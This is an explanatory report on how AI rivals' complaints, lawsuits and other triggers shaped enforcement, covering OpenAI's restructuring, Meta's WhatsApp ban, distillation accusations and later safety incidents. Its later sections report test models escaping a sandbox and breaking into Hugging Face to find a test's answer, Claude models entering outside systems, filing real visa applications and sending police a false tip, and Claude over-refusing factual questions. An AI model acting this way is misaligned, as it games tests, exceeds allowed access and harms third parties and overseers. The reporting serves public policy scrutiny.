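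Meta wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024, asking him to block the change. Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024) reports Meta's argument that the change would set a precedent for startups to enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to become profitable. The press accounts don't suggest that Meta proposed a safety condition. Both states had already begun looking into the plan. Jennings opened her review on 9 October in response to news of it, and on 6 December one of Bonta's deputies asked OpenAI how it intended to transfer the charity's assets.

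The nonprofits' campaign grew in April 2025. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, asked Bonta to stop OpenAI from diverting charitable assets to private profit. Former OpenAI employees asked the California and Delaware attorneys general to preserve the nonprofit's control, explicitly on safety grounds. AP's *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* quotes one of them, the engineer Nisan Stiennon, saying that OpenAI might one day build technology that "could get us all killed".

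### California turns Musk down

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also asked Bonta for *relator* status, which allows a private person to sue on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused on 14 April 2025, in a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). The office said that a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk appeared to want the charity's assets "for his own use".

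A relator speaks for the public, so a commercial interest counts against the applicant. The antitrust rule in *Brunswick* is nearly the reverse, because it requires a private plaintiff to show an injury of its own. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. In June the office refused to reconsider.

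Bonta's investigation continued without Musk. On 5 May, three weeks after the refusal, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general.

### The October agreements

The California Department of Justice signed its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced similar terms the next day. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors.

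On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee must approve the company's actions on these issues. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

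OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its mission. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office each quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. If the parties disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides.

It is harder to say who was responsible for each term, because the negotiations were private. The public documents allow a rough attribution:

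| Term | Before the restructuring | Who had publicly pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints and removes directors | Nonprofit controlled the business directly | Former employees; Musk, by opposing the conversion; Delaware, as an aim of its review |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Mission came first in all decisions | Delaware, as an aim of its review; former employees, by asking to keep the old safeguards |
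| Safety committee can halt releases | It already could | No outside author is known |
| Company adopts the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles | Charter already applied | Delaware, whose office called this a key concession |
| Annual reports, regular meetings, advance notice | Officials had only their general powers | No rival is known to have asked |

The strongest safety term, the committee's power to halt releases, predates this negotiation. The California agreement says that the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, and refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, before the restructuring plan became public. The officials kept the committee under the nonprofit and made the promise enforceable. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no say over safety.

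Delaware's account of its aims comes from a press release issued after the deal, when the office had good reason to present the result as what it had always wanted. But only Jennings and Bonta could grant or withhold the assurance OpenAI needed, and in the release the office attributes the change of plan in May to their prompting, not to any complainant.

Outside advocates gave the deal a mixed review. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had lobbied both officials, called it a substantial improvement on the December plan but weaker than the original structure. The coalition regretted that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that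 the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

### Musk's trial and what came out of it

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

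The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke its promises to donors or whether Musk's facts were wrong. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, though the judge suggested that this would be difficult. It is not clear whether he has filed. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that an appeal would probably concern when he should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if he won, the question of whether OpenAI broke its promises could therefore stay open.

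Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back. This answers part of Weissman's objection, but it is unclear from his testimony when or why the delays happened, and they may have come before the agreements. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which is hard to reconcile with a committee that is supposed to overrule the company. Both statements are from the trial transcript, as reported in Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance with the agreements as of September.

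The review found that the nonprofit had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. It also found that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do by late October. Until it did, everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review, by advocates who had wanted stricter terms, could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier escapes. It rated the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant", which is a suspicion rather than a finding. Still, the committee's power to halt a release does little about a model that causes harm before anyone proposes to release it. The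 committee can also review development, but only if someone tells it what is going wrong.

### OpenAI asks for an investigation of Musk

On 6 April 2026, shortly before the trial, OpenAI made its own complaint to Bonta and Jennings. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain.

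Neither attorney general is known to have responded publicly. OpenAI's accusations were not new to them. Its counterclaims in Musk's lawsuit, filed a year before the letter, had described a campaign of press attacks, harassing legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", and in August 2025 the judge declined to dismiss them. Bonta's office had also formed its own view of Musk's motives before the letter arrived. The trial, which would cover much of the same history, was only weeks away, so the officials could learn most of what the letter contained by waiting.

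### How much did the rivals add?

Meta's letter seems to have added very little. It arrived after both reviews had started, and Public Citizen had already made the letter's central argument, that OpenAI should not use a charity's assets to build a private business.

Musk's influence is harder to dismiss. In October 2025, Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half (Fortune, 2025). That puts the start at about April 2024, soon after Musk's first lawsuit but also after Public Citizen's early letters. The lawsuit also made the original plan riskier for OpenAI, because a court might have unwound the new structure after investors had paid for it. OpenAI was unlikely to credit Musk for its change of course, so its not mentioning him doesn't show that he had no influence. Still, nobody has produced a document in which an official adopts one of his proposals.

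Musk's clearest possible effect was on price. In January 2025 the nonprofit's reported stake in the new company was about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used. A month later, Musk's group offered $97 billion. In October the nonprofit received 26%, worth $130 billion. At that valuation, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. Even an insincere offer from a rival makes a much lower figure hard to defend to officials who must judge whether the charity got a fair deal. But Public Citizen had been arguing about the price since 2024, and Jennings had hired her own financial adviser, so the bid was at most one cause.

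More money for the charity does not guarantee more safety. The nonprofit also received the right to extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The nonprofit that would receive the shares also decides, through a committee of its board, whether to hold back a model.

The rivals' involvement also hurt the other critics. When the nonprofits petitioned Bonta, Musk's lawyer described them as having joined Musk, which made it easier to mistake them for a competitor's allies. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus, and it later subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed it. Bonta's office sensibly refused to let Musk act for the public but kept investigating the conduct he had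 complained about.

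## What else have AI companies asked enforcers to do about each other?

Most complaints between AI companies have been about reaching customers, and complaints that are mainly about safety are rare. Less than a year after Meta asked California to block OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI gave evidence against Meta to Italy's competition authority in a dispute over access to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese developers of copying their models.

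### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

Companies connect their own software to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. An airline can use it to answer passengers' questions. From 2023 the makers of AI assistants also used it, so that people could chat with an assistant in WhatsApp. In March 2025 Meta began building its own assistant, Meta AI, into the app.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar AI developers from using the interface if an assistant was the main thing they offered. The ban applied to new developers immediately and to existing services from 15 January 2026. A restaurant could still use a chatbot to take orders, and Meta AI remained available.

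The interim decision by Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), sets out both sides' arguments in detail. The small companies had the most to lose. Luzia, an assistant owned by the Spanish company Factoría Elcano, started on messaging apps. When Elcano tried to move its WhatsApp users to a separate app in 2024, monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. The Interaction Company of California designed its assistant, Poke, to work inside messaging apps. OpenAI had plenty of other customers, but it said nearly everyone who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp used it only there.

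Meta replied that the ban affected fewer than ten of about 600,000 business accounts in the EU, and that general-purpose chatbots were straining a system built for something else. The AGCM found no evidence of this strain. Rival chatbots accounted for less than 1% of WhatsApp's daily messages, and Meta AI was running on the same infrastructure. OpenAI had also offered to share the costs. According to OpenAI, Meta answered that it was a matter of strategic priorities.

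Meta's better argument was that chatbots don't need WhatsApp, since Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok had all grown without it. Elcano answered that a large company's success elsewhere is weak evidence about a small one with no other route to users, and the fall in Luzia's users supports that. The claim that the ban threatened OpenAI is much less plausible. In an internal document from June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was on WhatsApp partly to "counter Meta's distribution advantage", which is a normal commercial aim.

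### Three authorities and one contract

Italy's AGCM was already investigating Meta when the terms changed, having opened a case in July 2025 about the prominent place Meta AI had in WhatsApp. OpenAI gave evidence on 20 October, five days after the new terms appeared. The AGCM widened its case to cover the terms on 25 November, and in early December Interaction, Elcano and OpenAI joined and asked for an urgent order. On 22 December the AGCM told Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. The rivals probably helped to extend the case, though they did not start it.

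In Brazil the complaint clearly came first. Luzia and Zapia, an assistant made by Brainlogic AI, complained to the country's competition authority, CADE, on 21 November 2025 (CADE, 2026). CADE's investigators suspended Meta's terms on 12 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta’s update*. Meta appealed and asked a court to put the order on hold. On 4 March CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order and gave Meta five days to comply. In April it upheld a fine for non-compliance, which would keep growing daily until Meta proved full compliance, and said that chatbots must be able to operate without additional charges.

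The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area except Italy. Quartz, citing Reuters, attributes the investigation to complaints from Interaction, the French start-up Agentik and an unnamed Spanish company. There must have been at least one more, because Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that half the complainants were American.

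The Commission sent Meta charges in February 2026. On 4 March Meta let the rival assistants back in for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the earlier ban and sent new charges in April. Ribera called the fee unsustainable for competitors but gave no figures. If a developer paid, for example, 5 cents for each reply, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the developer about €15 a month, which a free assistant could not recover.

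A fee isn't exclusionary in itself, though. Meta charged for chatbot conversations until November 2024, when it made them free. Luzia told the AGCM that its payments had started at about $5,000 a month and passed $1 million just over a year later, and it had stayed on the service. This history weakens both Meta's claim that such chatbots never belonged on WhatsApp and the idea that they can survive only if access is free.

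On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. It was the Commission's second use of interim measures since the current procedural rules took effect in 2004.

The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reported that Interaction was "very happy". Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported Meta's complaint that the Commission was letting OpenAI "and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The objection has some merit, because the evidence of harm was strongest for small companies and the order helps large ones too. The Commission could have limited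 the fee instead, but it would then have had to work out a fair price in a fast-changing market, whereas Meta already knew how to apply its old terms.

The Commission later extended its case to Italy, so the Italian authority closed its own on 8 June (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). Meta appealed against the Commission's order in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order, but a court can, as a judge did in 2001 with the Commission's interim measures against IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about technical pressure and about whether the assistants needed WhatsApp.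 These findings are all provisional, and whether Meta broke EU law remains undecided.

Meta's terms were public, but officials could not have learned from them what happened to users who had to move. The complainants supplied that evidence. The Commission issued its order less than eight months after Meta announced the ban, while Foundem, a price comparison site, waited nearly eight years for a decision against Google.

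Some economists and lawyers think officials moved too fast. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that new companies keep entering the AI market and that early intervention may distort competition, though it accepts that waiting is risky too. In this case the risks were uneven, because a mistaken intervention would mean Meta had carried some competitors' messages for free for up to three years, whereas a company like Interaction might have closed while the Commission waited to act on a sound case.

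### Apple, OpenAI and the view from Brussels

In August 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system in a deal announced in June 2024. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs alleged that the deal was exclusive and that Apple ranked xAI's chatbot, Grok, too low in its App Store and delayed Grok's updates. They put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65% and OpenAI's share of chatbots at 80%. They asked for an injunction and triple damages.

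Under the antitrust injury rule from *Brunswick*, the plaintiffs have to show that Grok lost users because the deal kept it off the iPhone, not because people preferred ChatGPT. That is harder to show because iPhone owners could download Grok throughout. In January 2026 Apple also chose Google's Gemini to power a new version of Siri, so OpenAI was not its only partner by then.

The judge refused to dismiss the case in autumn 2025 but did not decide whether the allegations were true. No public enforcer appears to have taken it up, so it is a private dispute rather than competitor-instigated enforcement. OpenAI was in the unusual position of being accused of shutting competitors out of the iPhone while complaining about being shut out elsewhere.

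OpenAI took its own concerns to Brussels at a meeting with Ribera on 24 September 2025. Bloomberg, citing the Commission's notes, reported that the company described difficulty competing with entrenched companies and urged officials to stop large platforms from locking in their customers. OpenAI did not file a formal complaint, so the Commission was not obliged to give it a decision.

In July 2026 the Commission used the Digital Markets Act to tell Google how to treat competing AI assistants fairly on Android phones, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. ICLE describes the aim as giving other companies' AI services access to Android features comparable to what Google's own services get. OpenAI stood to gain, but so did all other companies with competing assistants, and nobody has produced a document linking the measures to the September meeting. The Commission also already had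 the power to act against Google without a complaint, so the meeting is weak evidence of influence.

### Copying by distillation

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

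In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was still using distillation to "free-ride" on American research. OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including by routing requests through other companies.

Later that month, Anthropic made more specific accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from internet addresses, the technical details of their requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

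These figures come from Anthropic, the complainant, which did not release the underlying records. The accusation is plausible because the company can see its own traffic, but outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. The counts also don't measure how much the copying helped. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. A small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable, but that many exchanges are unlikely to explain most of what a leading model can do.

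Anthropic also argued that copying poses a safety risk. American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, but a copy may not refuse them. If the copy's developer publishes its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run it without supervision.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI reported that, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This doesn't show that distillation caused the difference. A developer who trains on another model's answers can choose to keep the refusals or leave them out. People can also strip the safeguards from any model whose weights are public, including one that a company trained honestly. Stopping distillation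 would therefore not make published models safe, though it might slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, which lets a competitor save on research they have paid for and then sell a similar product for less. Anthropic also argued that the attacks strengthened the case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported and that would hold back the same competitors. The accusation of free-riding is open to the reply that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

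### What US officials did about it

Congress had relied on a company's account before. In April 2025 the select committee published a report on DeepSeek that found it highly likely the company had used unlawful distillation and quoted information from OpenAI to support this.

The White House responded to the newer accusations in April 2026 with a memo to federal agencies. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic had used the same phrase and a similar number two months earlier, which suggests that its account influenced the memo, though officials may also have had their own intelligence. The memo imposed no penalty, but Kratsios said the government would share information with American developers and look for ways to hold the groups accountable.

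On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

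It is unclear whether the chairs drew on OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations. Their main argument does not depend on those accusations, because a company that relies on a Chinese model runs the same security risk however the developer trained it. The remedy would only partly suit the two companies. A ban would remove cheap competitors from some contracts, but strong American open models would compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

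### Sorting the complaints by subject

The table sorts complaints by what the complainant wanted to change rather than by their wording, because almost any grievance can be described as a matter of safety or national security. It includes Amazon's report about Fable 5 for comparison.

| Complaint | Main subject | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot makers about WhatsApp | Market access | Interim orders in the EU, Italy and Brazil |
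| X and xAI about Apple and OpenAI | Market access | Nothing known; a private lawsuit |
| OpenAI about large platforms | Market access | Android measures ten months later, with no proven link |
| OpenAI and Anthropic about distillation | Intellectual property, with national security and safety arguments | A White House memo |
| Amazon about Fable 5 | Safety and national security | An order that took the model offline for 18 days |

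Some disputes involve more than one of these subjects. ICLE notes that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's AI agent entered customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. An agent that hides what it is could be a real security problem, but keeping it out would also keep shoppers on Amazon's own pages.

Companies mostly report conduct that makes them lose customers, and they can document it well because it happens to them. Elcano knew how many users it had lost, and Anthropic could count the requests it received, but neither could have said much about whether a competitor tested its models properly before release.

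In the arguments that the AGCM recorded in the WhatsApp case, the two sides discussed reach, infrastructure and cost, but not whether the assistants were safe for users. Safety might have mattered there, because more than 60% of the EU's population uses WhatsApp and the remedy opened it to every general-purpose assistant that accepted the old terms. A safety condition would have made access harder for the complainants, and Meta would have had to explain why its own assistant met it.

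Amazon's report shows that companies sometimes raise safety problems, but it concerned a flaw in a product on sale, which Amazon's researchers could test themselves. The escape of OpenAI's test models into Hugging Face happened inside a developer's own systems, which competitors cannot test. No AI company is publicly known to have asked an enforcer to act because a competitor was monitoring its internal models badly or had broken its own safety policy.

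Companies also keep quiet about practices they share. Authors and publishers brought the complaints about training on copyrighted books, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to join them. Companies probably have no reason to complain about rivals releasing models under time pressure either.

The known cases may exaggerate the pattern, because a tip to an American agency often leaves no public record. Amazon's call became public only because the government's response was so drastic. AI companies may have reported other safety problems that officials resolved quietly.

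## What has prompted AI safety enforcement apart from rivals?

Most official action on AI safety so far has started with someone other than a competitor. Parents and journalists prompted an inquiry into chatbots, state officials opened their own investigations, and in 2026 developers began reporting what their own models had done. Competitors still influenced some of these episodes, though not by complaining to an enforcer.

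### Parents, reporters and companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they handle chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, particularly with children. The orders went to Alphabet, Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), Snap, xAI, OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI.

Pressure had been building for about a year before the FTC issued its orders. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Twelve days later the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his death, relying on logs of his conversations with ChatGPT. The Washington Times (2025) reported that technology watchdogs had also warned about sexual conversations with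 teenagers. The FTC covered much the same ground in its orders, asking what the companies did to test companion chatbots for safety, limit the harm to children, and tell parents about the risks.

The FTC's orders began a study, which can lead to enforcement. Such studies often take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and Lennett, in *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children*, noted that the agency had set no timeline. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, before the FTC had sent its orders. In October, California passed a law requiring safeguards and letting families sue, and in November Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably did more than the inquiry to prompt these changes.

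No competitor is known to have asked for the inquiry, which would have invited the same questions about its own chatbots.

### The states investigate OpenAI

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). A source told Reuters that the subpoena sought information on advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, minors, older people, and the company's models and internal policies (*OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. Earlier that month, Florida sued the company, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

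A competitor's complaint usually concerns one contract or product. The states' subpoena was closer to a police patrol, since it covered much of the business and would turn up problems nobody had reported.

Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. It is unclear how much of that case came from the June subpoena.

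### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and service credentials, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face to find the test's solution. OpenAI said it was publishing early findings to help defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

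Reuters found that the attack lasted for days and that OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it (*US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, carried by Deccan Chronicle). The victim was therefore the first to raise the alarm in public.

In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. On 26 August it and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack on Hugging Face, though Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some things out.

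### Anthropic checks its own records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during testing. The OpenAI incident had prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic found six runs of concern.

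Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfigured test environment, involving the outside testing company Irregular, was connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic tried to contact all three affected organisations, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

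A rival's action exposed these break-ins without anyone filing a complaint. OpenAI's statement showed Anthropic what kind of failure to search for and made the search more urgent. If the incidents had come out later some other way, people would have asked why Anthropic had not checked after such an obvious warning. By disclosing them itself, the company could also point out that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. Nobody can say how much competition mattered compared with ordinary caution, since a careful company with no competitors might have done the same review.

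Anthropic's disclosure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was damaging enough to the company to be credible. Two of the three victims did not know anything had happened, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time. The company also urged other laboratories to review their own records.

This pressure on competitors doesn't work well against a developer that never searches its test records, though. Such a developer has no findings to hide, and outsiders can't easily tell it from one that searched and found nothing.

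*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own disclosures, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. It does not list complaints from competitors.

### From state letters to a reporting order

Officials reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack. By 4 August, 15 Republican attorneys general had opened an inquiry, according to Whitford's *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a multi-state letter, states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 21 August, looking for violations of its consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's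 Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a more specific interest because OpenAI had made safety commitments to him in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying POLITICO, reported that he opened his own investigation in early September and said his office had been involved "since the start".

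The law gave these officials little basis for action. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad federal rule required AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. California had a reporting law, but state officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below its threshold. EU rules did cover the incident, and OpenAI notified the authorities there, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that those rules may not cover future incidents.

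On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Without an exact date, outsiders cannot tell whether the July disclosures prompted it. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi's source said the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify.

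Anthropic had meanwhile found more incidents in its records. A model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website, one in May and the rest in August. Another had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised the delay.

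On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had unveiled days earlier, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called the process "not optional" in a statement published in Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). But the statement included no penalty, and it referred to a memorandum that the leading developers had signed, not to a statute.

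A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, containing a model before restarting it, and notifying the government. The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The visa applications probably qualify, but a jailbreak does not, because someone is deliberately steering the model.

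The agencies also want to hear about near-misses. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near-misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. Only the developer can report most near-misses.

Hoefer also notes that a candid report is useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what a company knew and when. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made the most prominent disclosures, received the FTC's first subpoenas. The agency said its investigation covered others too, and it may have started with the largest developers. Still, a third company could reasonably conclude that searching its records creates legal risk. The reporting order does little to solve this problem, since a company cannot report what it hasn't looked for.

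### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The two companies had already cooperated on safety testing in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's publicly available models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. But it judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer errors but were less useful. Claude models followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 at resisting some jailbreaks.

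Anthropic's praise of OpenAI's o3 is more persuasive than its criticism of GPT-4o, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor. OpenAI also knew about the testing in advance and could reply in detail, unlike the target of a confidential tip.

The tests led to no known enforcement, and it's hard to identify any changes they caused in the models. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, was better at resisting misuse and less prone to flattering users, but it had been developing that model before the results came out. The cooperation was also narrow. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

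### The missing report on Grok 4

xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a *system card*, the document in which developers describe a model's safety tests. A day earlier, an existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X.

Researchers at two of xAI's competitors publicly criticized it for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had faults in their release practices. Google had been late that spring in publishing a report on one of its models, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

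xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The criticism may have hurried it along, but journalists and safety groups were asking for the same thing, and the company never credited its critics.

Barak and Marks had no American enforcer to turn to because no law then required such a report. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and lets the attorney general seek penalties. The bill was under discussion before Grok 4 came out.

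### How the origins compare

The table adds Amazon's report on Fable 5 as an example of a rival going directly to the government.

| What set it off | Subject | Evidence | Speed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and journalists | Chatbots and children | Chat logs and a leaked company document | Four weeks from the Reuters story to the FTC's orders | A study; new limits for teenagers |
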